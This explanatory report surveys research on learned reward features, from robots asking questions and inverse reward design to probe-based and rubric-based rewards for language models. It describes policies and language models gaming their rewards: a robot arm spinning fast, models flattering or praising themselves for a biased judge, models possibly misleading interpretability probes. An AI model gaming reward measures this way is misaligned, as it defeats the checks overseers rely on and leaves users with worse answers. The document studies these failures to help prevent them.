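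In simulations of two table-top scenes, the corrected beliefs improved the paths the robot chose by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard way of choosing questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one scene with two underspecified features. The researchers checked the results on paths set aside for testing, using the simulated person's weights to define the right answer.

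In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each led to a significantly more accurate reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, and participants rated the workload at about 17 out of 100 with them and 25 without. But participants didn't significantly prefer having the explanations, and some wanted to balance several goals themselves.

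This last complaint matches a problem in the simulations. When only one feature was unclear, robots that gave explanations improved over the first few questions and then got slightly worse. Someone who judges two paths only by their distance from a person can show the robot that distance matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

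The user study gave the robot the correct groups of features, so it didn't test whether the robot could find the unclear ones by itself. In the simulations, the robot sometimes put a well-demonstrated feature in the wrong group, which threw away good information. The researchers also told participants the four goals of the task and measured success against weights they had chosen. The study shows that people can help a robot recover a known goal efficiently, but it doesn't test whether the features describe what people care about.

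In one test, a real robot arm carried a knife past a stove and a spot that stood for a cat. Its stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the hob. Because a stove is large, the robot's hand could pass close to the stove's edge while the feature still recorded a safe distance. Questions about the feature's weight can't reveal this error to the robot, because it uses the same measurement to interpret every answer.

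### Letting a language model choose

A designer can also ask a language model to suggest features from a description of the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, as an example, but its own experiments use a language model for the narrower job of removing irrelevant features from a list.

The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and the full list of features. In the coffee scene, the list included the tilt of the cup and the distances from the laptop, the person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. For each feature, they asked the model whether a typical person would expect that ignoring it would often lead to a clearly bad outcome, and told it to answer no if in doubt.

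They asked ten times about each feature and took a majority vote. The larger the share of votes against a feature, the more strongly the robot pulled that feature's weight towards 0. If the apple was judged irrelevant in eight of the ten answers, the pull was 80% as strong as after a unanimous vote.

Robots that used this filter without looking for underspecified features did better than robots that used the standard method, but not as well as robots that did both. This makes sense because the distance between a coffee cup and an apple can seem important by coincidence in a few demonstrations, and a language model can filter it out as something people rarely care about.

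The filter judges features by what a typical person would want, which may not match what a particular user wants. Suppose a user has a severe banana allergy and doesn't want the robot to carry her spoon near a banana. A model told to answer no in doubtful cases would probably remove the banana feature. Ordinary comparisons could restore some of the feature's weight, because the robot's belief about that weight is concentrated near 0 rather than fixed at 0. But when the robot asks her to focus on another feature, it assumes that bananas play no part in her answer, so it learns nothing about them.

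The language model is also given no states, only a feature's name and a short description, such as "distance from end-effector to stove". It can therefore approve staying away from a stove without detecting that the distance is measured from the wrong point. If it proposed a new feature, such as keeping away from the person's face, someone would still have to turn that phrase into a number, either by writing a formula or by teaching it with traces, and then test the number in states where the robot might go wrong.

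## Does a learned feature remove the error or move it?

The woman with the coffee cup has taught her robot to compute how close the cup is to her. The robot's reward now accounts for her comfort, but it depends on a neural network trained on a few short recordings. If the network's output is wrong for some position of the arm, the reward is wrong there too, and training may steer the robot towards that position.

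A learned feature has to meet three requirements before a designer can rely on it:

- Expressibility: some function of the feature learner's inputs equals c in every state.
- Identification: the available data single out c among the functions that fit them.
- Robustness under optimisation: the feature still tracks c in the states that a policy trained on it visits.

A network that receives the robot's joint angles but not the woman's position cannot express a feature that depends on where she is. Records of treatments and outcomes cannot identify harm, however many there are, because two populations with different harms can produce the same records. A feature can also match almost every test label and still fail under optimisation, because the test states come from behaviour before the optimisation.

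If the data determined c exactly, the learned feature would be robust, because a function that equals c everywhere has no errors to exploit. In practice, training leaves some errors, often in states unlike the training data, so a designer has to check robustness separately.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of concepts, R = Σ wᵢcᵢ, and the robot uses estimated weights and learned features, R̂ = Σ ŵᵢĉᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ ŵᵢcᵢ gives

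R̂ − R = Σ ŵᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ) + Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)cᵢ

The first sum is the feature learner's part of the error, and the second is the weights' part.

Suppose closeness runs from 0 to 1 and its true weight is −2, but the robot uses −3. When the cup is 10 centimetres from the woman, the correct closeness is 0.9, but the network outputs 0.5. The true reward is −1.8 and the robot's is −1.5, an error of 0.3. The feature learner contributes −3 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 1.2 to this error and the wrong weight contributes (−3 + 2) × 0.9 = −0.9, so the two mistakes mostly cancel. At 5 centimetres, suppose the network correctly outputs 1. The feature learner now contributes 0, but the total error is larger, at −1, because nothing offsets the wrong weight.

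Asking the woman how much closeness matters can correct the weight but not the network. How the error divides between the two also depends on the feature's units. If ĉ were exactly half of c in every state, doubling the weight would give the correct reward, although neither part of the error would be 0. A designer therefore has to set the feature's scale before attributing the error to either part.

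The formula also shows how adding a missing feature changes the error. While closeness was missing, its weight was 0, and it contributed an error of −wc, or 1.8 at 10 centimetres. With the right weight and the imperfect network, it contributes w(ĉ − c), or 0.8 at the same distance. At that weight, adding the feature reduces this error wherever ĉ is closer to c than 0 is. But it can also create errors where there were none. If the network outputs 0.6 for an empty corner of the room, the robot will avoid that corner for no reason.

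### The argument that the error only moves

All this assumes that someone can label c. A designer who can't define wellbeing might ask labellers which of two conversations left a user better off. The labellers then have to apply the concept that the designer couldn't define, and the network learns to reproduce their answers. If the labellers share a mistaken idea of wellbeing, the network learns that too.

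Labellers also have blind spots, and the network may receive less information than they do. Let x be the feature learner's input in some state, ℓ the average label that the labellers would give that state, and m(x) the average of ℓ over all states that produce the same input. Then

ĉ − c = (ĉ − m(x)) + (m(x) − ℓ) + (ℓ − c)

The three terms are the errors from training, inputs and labellers. Suppose c is 1 for a spoonful of food that burns and 0 for a safe one. Labellers watch a video of a burning spoonful, and 30% of them notice the steam, so ℓ is 0.3. The robot's camera is too coarse to show steam, and the average label among spoonfuls that look the same to it is 0.1. The network outputs 0.15, so the total error is −0.85, made up of 0.05 from training, −0.2 from the inputs and −0.7 from the labellers.

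More labels from the same people would reduce only the training error, and a better camera would reduce the input error. The labellers' error is the largest, and to reduce it they would need a thermometer or a report from the person who ate the food. Testing the network on new labels from the same people wouldn't reveal this error, because the test would compare 0.15 with 0.3, not 1.

No amount of training can remove the input error either, because if a concept can't be expressed in the robot's inputs, adding a network between those inputs and the reward doesn't change that.

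### What happens when a robot picks the highest score

Optimisation makes the problem worse, even for a feature that is right on average. Suppose a robot picks the plan with the highest ĉ from 1,000 plans. Across the plans, c follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature's error, ĉ − c, has the same distribution and is independent of c.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24. Since ĉ is the sum of the concept and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1, its standard deviation is √2, and the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. The concept and the error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the winner's true value on the concept averages only about 2.3.

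| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The error averages 0 over all plans but 2.3 in the plan the robot picks out of 1,000, and it grows as the robot compares more plans. This error matters when the robot weighs one concept against another. If the chosen plan also ruined something worth 3, the robot would still prefer it to doing nothing, although the true result would be a loss of 0.7. A designer who knows how noisy the feature is can halve its weight, which makes the scores correct on average.

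But a robot without the feature would choose at random with respect to c, so its plan would be worth 0 on average. The noisy feature achieves about 71% of what a perfect one would, and here more search always gives better plans.

This depends on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose instead that the feature is perfect except for one plan in 1,000, which is disastrous but gets the highest score. A robot that compares 10 random plans has a 1% chance of choosing a disastrous one. The chance is 63% with 1,000 plans and over 99.99% with 10,000. Reinforcement learning moves towards high scores instead of sampling plans at random, so it may find the disastrous ones sooner.

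### Why a moved error can still be an improvement

The relocation argument shows that some error remains, but not that it is as large as before. Many labellers can recognise a concept they couldn't define. Most people can tell whether a cup is uncomfortably close, and a network that has learned this from them may have a much smaller error than a reward that omits it.

A separate feature is also easier to test. The woman can hold the cup in ten places and compare the robot's number with her own judgement. If she could only score the robot's whole performance, a low score might be due to the cup's tilt, its speed or its distance from her. The designer can also pay for better labels during testing than during training. For example, someone could check 200 meals with a thermometer and compare the readings with the network's output. This would reveal what the labellers missed, even if the robot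 never gets a thermometer.

The robot can use the same feature for other tasks, such as carrying a knife, so correcting the network once improves all of them. But the network's mistakes also affect all of them, and a network trained with coffee cups may be wrong about knives, which people want kept further away than cups.

These advantages depend on a check that is better than the original labels. A thermometer provides one for hot food. For wellbeing, a designer might ask users again after a month, but people disagree about whether those answers measure wellbeing.

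### High test accuracy and failed policies

In their main experiments, unlike the hidden-food one, Tien and colleagues tested how well reward models hold up under optimisation when their inputs contain everything they need. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on another 1,770 between new runs, and then trained a policy on its scores. In one task, a two-jointed arm called Reacher had to touch a target. In the others, a robot had to feed a person or scratch an itch on someone's arm.

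| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed even though training optimised the learned reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. It scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Its true return was −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the other policy.

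The training data contained a slight correlation between fast joints and high reward, so the model learned to give speed a small positive value, although the true reward gives it none. The error formula for weighted sums applies only roughly, because the model was a neural network. The speed feature was exact, so the error comes from its learned weight, ŵ, and is roughly (ŵ − 0) × speed. If ŵ is 0.01, a speed of 5 adds 0.05 to the reward, while a speed of 500 adds 5. The policy could therefore turn a small error in the weight into a large error in the reward by moving at speeds that were missing from the data.

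More data helped with feeding but not with scratching. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, the feeding policies succeeded in 5.7%, 43.7% and 60.3% of runs, while the scratching policies never succeeded in more than 1.3%. In a simpler task, a simulated robot had to run, and the true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. There, the reward model trained on the most data correctly ranked the policy trained on the true reward first. Misidentification is therefore not inevitable, and it seems less likely when the true reward is simple.

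The reward model with higher test accuracy was sometimes the worse one. When the simulated judge made mistakes, reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on fewer comparisons. The distance measure from the hidden-food experiment could be misleading in the same way. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from perfect preferences (0.165) when measured on the reward model's training data. In the states that policies visited during training, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 for noisy preferences and 0.130 for perfect ones.

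One possible remedy is to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and penalised the policy for it. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the second network too. They also tried collecting preferences about new behaviour over 50 rounds. In each round, they compared ten runs from the latest policy with each other and with the old runs, then updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still had low test error, and the policy still did badly. Tien and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary, so it is weak evidence against collecting feedback during training.

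### Removing features and adding "scratched"

Irrelevant inputs, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features, caused some of the trouble. Reacher's true reward depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the force used to turn the joints. The reward model also received the joint angles, their speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all these distractors greatly improved the policy. When some were left in, performance fell almost in proportion to their number.

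Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the reward for moving the spoon past the mouth came from a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The designer would have needed to replace this feature with the distance between the spoon and the mouth.

The scratching task shows how much the right feature can help. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itchy spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received everything needed to check these conditions, including readings from the previous moment. It still failed after the researchers increased the amount of data and the size of the network, removed the distractors and made the preferences perfect. When they added a feature called "scratched", which records whether the robot has completed a valid scratch, performance rose sharply. The policy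 also stayed closer to the reward model's training data, as the estimated divergence fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the relocation argument. The model could in principle have computed the new feature from its other inputs, so the feature added no information. It helped because the model no longer had to learn the rule from comparisons of whole runs. A feature can therefore make it possible to identify the right reward from the data, even if the model could already express that reward without it.

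But the programmers wrote the "scratched" feature by hand, and it was always correct. A network trained to recognise scratches would make some mistakes, and the policy might learn to exploit them. For example, if the network sometimes counted steady pressure as a scratch, the robot could learn to press on the person's arm without moving. Tien and colleagues suggest combining reward learning with methods that learn high-level features, such as Bobu and colleagues' feature traces, but they didn't test the combination.

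### Telling a reward model what to ignore

Recent work on language models tries to remove the influence of distractors that can't be deleted from the input. A reward model that reads an answer's text, for example, also has access to its length and layout. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) lists long-windedness, formatting and sycophancy among the attributes that reward models wrongly score highly. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to write altered versions of answers. Some versions improve or worsen one attribute that determines quality, while others change only something irrelevant, such as the layout.

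Suppose, for example, that most of the good medical answers in the training data use bullet points. "Prefer correct doses" and "prefer bullet points" then fit the preferences about equally well. Comparing a badly formatted answer that has the right dose with a neat one that has the wrong dose would distinguish the two rules.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the reward model instead of the examples. It divides the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into causal factors, which contain the information needed to predict the reward, and non-causal factors, such as length and style. The reward should stay the same when only the non-causal factors change.

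Both methods address identification by ruling out functions that fit the original preferences for the wrong reasons. But someone still has to decide which reasons are wrong. An answer may be long because it is padded or because it contains a necessary warning. Flattery is harder to deal with, because people may give an answer a thumbs-up because it flatters them. A method that looks for what causes the ratings would then keep flattery, and only a judgement from outside the ratings could exclude it. In Crome, a language model helps make these judgements when it writes the altered answers, so its mistakes can end up in the reward model.

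### Lava that looks like the target

A learned feature can also fail on something nobody thought to include in its training. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, simulated a robot crossing a map to reach a target. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The only terrain on the training map is dirt and grass, but the test maps also contain lava.

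Their method treats the designer's reward as evidence of what she wanted, and takes into account the environment she had in mind. If w* is the true weight vector and w̃ the one she wrote, the probability that she would write w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the vector of feature expectations that w̃ produces on the training map, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w*. Because the training map has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is 0, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot learns nothing about this weight and remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

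The robot then plans for the worst case. If its plausible weights for lava are −5, 0 and 4, it treats lava as worth −5 and goes around it. In a version where the robot had a ready-made lava feature, this worked much better than taking the designer's reward literally.

In the harder version, the robot received 50 sensor readings for each square of the map instead of terrain features, and each kind of terrain produced a different pattern of readings. The designer could either fit a linear formula that predicted the reward directly from the readings, or train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attach a reward to each label. The rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. On the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava.

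With the linear formula, inverse reward design avoided lava about as well as it had with the ready-made feature. With the classifier, all the methods did much worse. A classifier with only three labels has to give lava one of those labels, and there was a fairly good chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target, which would attract the robot to that square. For example, if a map has 20 lava squares and the classifier mislabels each as the target 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%.

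The classifier also made the robot's inference harder, because the method considered only linear rewards on the raw readings and the designer's reward was now a nonlinear function of them. The robot had to both find linear rewards that explained the designer's choice and work out how uncertain to be about lava. In this experiment, the learned feature made an unfamiliar state look familiar and made it harder for the robot to detect what it didn't know.

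A second feature can sometimes expose such an error. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but the first read lava as the target and the second read it as grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava is worth 1 when the reward depends on the first sensor and −0.2 when it depends on the second. A robot that plans for the worst case goes to the real target, which is worth 1 either way. This works only if the sensors make different mistakes. Two networks trained on labels from people with the same blind spot would probably give the same wrong answer.

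Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect the robot to need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also requires the true reward to be close to something the robot can represent. For instance, if the robot received terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward would be right.

### Modelling what the labeller believed

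Worst-case planning deals with states that the designer forgot, but labellers can also misjudge the states they are shown. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting people's feedback in light of what they believed. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved because they thought the hand was grasping the ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that modelled this mistaken belief could attribute their approval to grasping.

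In the paper's model, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature that a person cares about is present in a run ξ. After the person sees an observation o, such as a video, ε(o) lists how strongly they believe each feature is present. R lists how much the person values each feature. The true return of the run is λ(ξ)·R, and the person's feedback is ε(o)·R.

Lang and Forré give an example with four features of computer code. The ratings below assume that the evaluator values a vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

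| Code block | Believed vulnerability | Believed syntax errors | Believed simplicity | Believed validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. The learner can work out the values of the other three features from blocks A to D alone. But the evaluator never believed that any of these blocks contained a vulnerability, so any value for that feature fits the ratings, and the learner might end up rewarding vulnerabilities. Block E determines the value, because the evaluator spots a vulnerability there and rates the block −2. Validity contributes 3 to that rating, so the vulnerability must contribute −5.

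The learner also has to account for the fact that the evaluator missed the problem in block D. If it treated her as having noticed, blocks D and E would have the same features but ratings of 3 and −2, and no set of values could explain both.

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a person's head, so Lang and Forré ask when a different list will do. Suppose the designer's model has its own features, λ̂ for what happened and ε̂ for what the person believed. It is good enough to represent the person's values if a single matrix Ψ translates both lists into the person's terms:

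Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every run, and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o) for every observation

For example, the designer's model might list two kinds of vulnerability separately, while the evaluator uses only their total. Ψ then adds the two together.

The proof takes one line. If the designer's features have the weights ΨᵀR, the return of a run is

(ΨᵀR)·λ̂(ξ) = R·Ψλ̂(ξ) = R·λ(ξ)

which is the true return. The same calculation with ε̂ gives the person's feedback. The designer doesn't have to know Ψ, as long as it exists. Lang and Forré say that such a model covers the person's own.

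Coverage guarantees that the right reward is among the candidates, but the feedback may not be enough to identify it. For that, Lang and Forré need a second condition, completeness, which holds if every list λ̂(ξ) that can occur is a weighted combination of the lists ε̂(o). In the example with two kinds of vulnerability, one block like E is no longer enough. If the evaluator has spotted only the first kind, the value of the second is still unknown. A covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the person's own model, so adding features to be safe also increases the feedback needed.

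Prior knowledge can replace some of this feedback. In another example, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator can't tell a scene from its mirror image. A learner that allows any reward for pressing can't rule out a reward that favours one scene over its reflection. Building in the knowledge that mirror images should get the same reward removes the ambiguity.

The paper tentatively proposes building covering models from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. This relies on the hypothesis that people's concepts and beliefs are linear functions of such a model's internal features. The designer would also need to predict evaluators' mistaken beliefs, and errors in those predictions could lead to a wrong reward. The translation also has to be exact, because if it is slightly wrong in some states, a policy trained on the resulting reward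 may learn to reach those states, and the theorems don't bound the harm.

The translation Ψ also can't supply information that is missing from the model's input. If nothing in that input depends on the temperature of the food, no Ψ can distinguish a burning spoonful from a safe one.

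## What happens when a language model's learned concepts serve as the reward?

The covering models that Lang and Forré propose need features close to people's own concepts, and a large language model is the obvious source. Its training text contains many examples of people calling things harmful, kind or inaccurate, and it can apply these words to cases that no designer listed. A designer can use this ability as a reward by measuring a concept inside the model, or by describing the concept in words and having a model judge whether an answer fits the description.

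### Rewarding corrections with probes

A probe is a small network that predicts something from a larger model's internal activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography.

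Gemma first wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted every checkable claim, nearly 5 million in all. It then used web search to label each claim as supported, unsupported or undecidable. It checked each claim twice, and a claim counted as undecidable if the two checks disagreed. About 23% of the claims were unsupported.

Next, the researchers showed Gemma each unsupported claim, told it that the claim might be false, and had it stand by the claim, correct it or retract it. Gemma did this badly. It stood by 39% of the claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without adding a new one. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. The researchers used the labels from both rounds to train four probes:

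| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a word belongs to the same claim as the word before it |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part of the claim that was wrong |

Reinforcement learning then ran for 360 steps. At each step Gemma wrote new answers, the localisation and classification probes picked out claims with at least a 70% chance of being false, and Gemma produced 32 responses to each. The correction and retraction probes scored these responses, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

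The reward could not consist of probe scores alone, because a probe trained to recognise successful corrections is not trained to measure whether the text is readable or specific. The researchers had the original Gemma judge these qualities separately. For example, a response that the correction probe scores at 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 if it passes every check, 0.65 if it is less precise than it should be, 0 if it is too vague to be useful, and −0.2 if it is unreadable. A retraction with the same probe score starts at 0.52, because retractions are easier to learn and the researchers preferred corrections. A further adjustment steers retractions towards 40% of the total.

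### What the 58% consists of

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. It included the trained model, the probes that monitor its answers, and a step that generates 32 responses to each suspect claim and uses the probes to choose one. Averages over three evaluation runs show where the reduction came from:

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction in percentage points |
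|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma without the monitoring | 15.8 | 10 |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| Credit for the errors that these resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the 10-point reduction comes from the trained model by itself, so anyone who runs it without the probes should expect about that much. The 35-point reduction arises because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Much of this effect needs no training. *Features as Rewards*, a blog post by Goodfire, the company behind the research, reports that inserting the untrained model's own corrections and retractions gives a 24.9-point reduction.

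Training improved the corrections and retractions. With one response per claim and nothing inserted into the answer, the share of detected hallucinations that Gemma fixed or properly retracted rose from about 17% to 52%. A simpler method, in which Gemma learned to imitate the interventions used to train the probes, reduced hallucinations by a total of 39% when the same probes monitored its answers. The probe reward therefore seems to add something beyond the data used to train the probes, although the researchers evaluated the simpler method only once.

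The training also had a drawback that the headline figure accounts for but does not show separately. The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. Before training, Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of these claims when it gave a single response. After training, it almost never did, probably because the reward rules give credit for corrections and retractions but none for standing by a claim. A more accurate correction probe would not teach the model to defend a true statement, because the error is in the rules that turn probe scores into rewards.

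Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost at least $344,064, the price of one web search for each of 32,768 responses per step. This comparison leaves out Gemini's labels for the roughly 660,000 corrections and retractions, which would add about $23,000 at the same price per search. A designer could reuse those labels in later runs.

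### Where the probe's idea of truth comes from

The classification probe is trained to predict Gemini's verdict from Gemma's activations. Gemini is therefore the labeller, in the previous section's terms, and its errors pass into the reward. If Gemini relies on an unreliable website, for example, the probe learns to repeat the mistake. The evaluation would miss it too, because it uses the same grader, instructions and search tool. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are mostly consistent by construction, and they checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches.

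The probe also introduces errors. In the full system, the monitoring caught only 56% of the hallucinations. Some facts, such as the birthplace of someone who hardly appears in Gemma's training text, may not be represented in its activations at all, in which case no probe on those activations could check claims about them.

During training, the reward probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text. If they had used activations from the model being trained, that model could have raised its reward by changing them while still making the same false claims. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, uses a frozen copy for the same reason. The forum thread *goodfire and training on interpretability* discusses the general worry that training against a method for inspecting models eventually makes it less reliable.

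Freezing the copy doesn't prevent the trained model from finding text that misleads the probes. This doesn't seem to have happened much over 360 steps, since Gemini's grades improved as training went on. Prasad and colleagues say further optimisation might change this.

About 3% of answers went wrong in a way the reward couldn't measure. In one, the model was writing about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, when it wrongly retracted a statement and claimed not to know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. The reward scores each intervention separately, outside the answer, so it doesn't measure how a retraction affects the paragraphs that follow.

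Factual claims are a favourable test for this method because a web search can often show whether they are true. Prasad and colleagues would like to apply it to sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI found in its GPT-4o update. A grader could label flattering answers, but a web search would not show whether the flattery left a particular user worse off.

### Scoring answers against written criteria

Instead of using a probe, a designer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks become the reward. A constitution works similarly but consists of general principles that apply to every prompt, as in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022.

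Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, negative for things an answer should avoid, and let g_k be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = [ Σ_(w_k>0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k<0) |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to stating a correct dose of paracetamol, 3 to saying when to call a doctor, and −2 to recommending aspirin. An answer with the right dose, no aspirin and nothing about doctors scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge mistakes a remark about clinic opening hours for advice on when to call, the judge's error raises the score to 1. If the answer also contains three false statements about fevers, even a perfect judge leaves the score unchanged, because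 the rubric is worded without any criterion that covers them.

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

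### When the judge is wrong

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the model had just started to receive credit for and calculated what share of this credit the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend.

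Testing the weak judge on ordinary answers would have made it look much more reliable. On medical answers from before the training, about 10% of its marks gave credit that most of the panel refused. The two measures have different denominators, but the contrast fits the selection effect from the previous section, since training favours whatever the judge overrates. In about a third of the judge's mistakes, a criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In another third, it credited something that the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

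HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gives an outside check. Under the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar decline more closely. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, grade the answers to new questions every 20 steps. On hard medical questions, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

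We can learn little from the size of the gap between two judges' scores, because one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the curves. A judge that always marks 10 points too low would shift its curve down, but the curve would not fall while the other rises. This argument doesn't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the answers change. As supporting evidence, the researchers report that the answers became more uniform and template-like late in training.

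To slow the decline, the researchers removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion always counted toward the reward. They removed the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, which kept the scores comparable. With half the criteria removed, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Removing criteria at random makes a shortcut less rewarding, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the rubric.

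Both experiments use models to detect the errors of other models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this difficulty by planting the error themselves. They add a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b

where b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features they tried were certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions.

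In six of the eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. In the other two settings, the model never began to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those answers for the model to come across it.

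The timing of exploitation varied a lot. In the instruction-following runs, it began around step 116 for the favoured words and around step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common. When a bias rewards a feature that good answers already tend to have, rewarding good answers also reinforces that feature, and the bias is harder to notice. The clean score comes from the same kind of judge without the bonus, so the experiment measures only the planted error and not any errors the judge already had.

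If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same reward, training cannot favour one answer over another, even if the reward is correct. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge's rewards tie, separately from its accuracy. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* notes the same problem with probes, since one that classifies held-out examples well may give almost the same reward to everything the current model produces.

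### When the wording leaves something out

Better judges fixed much of the first fault, so Mahmoud and colleagues could look for the second. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

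The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale, made without the rubric, show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

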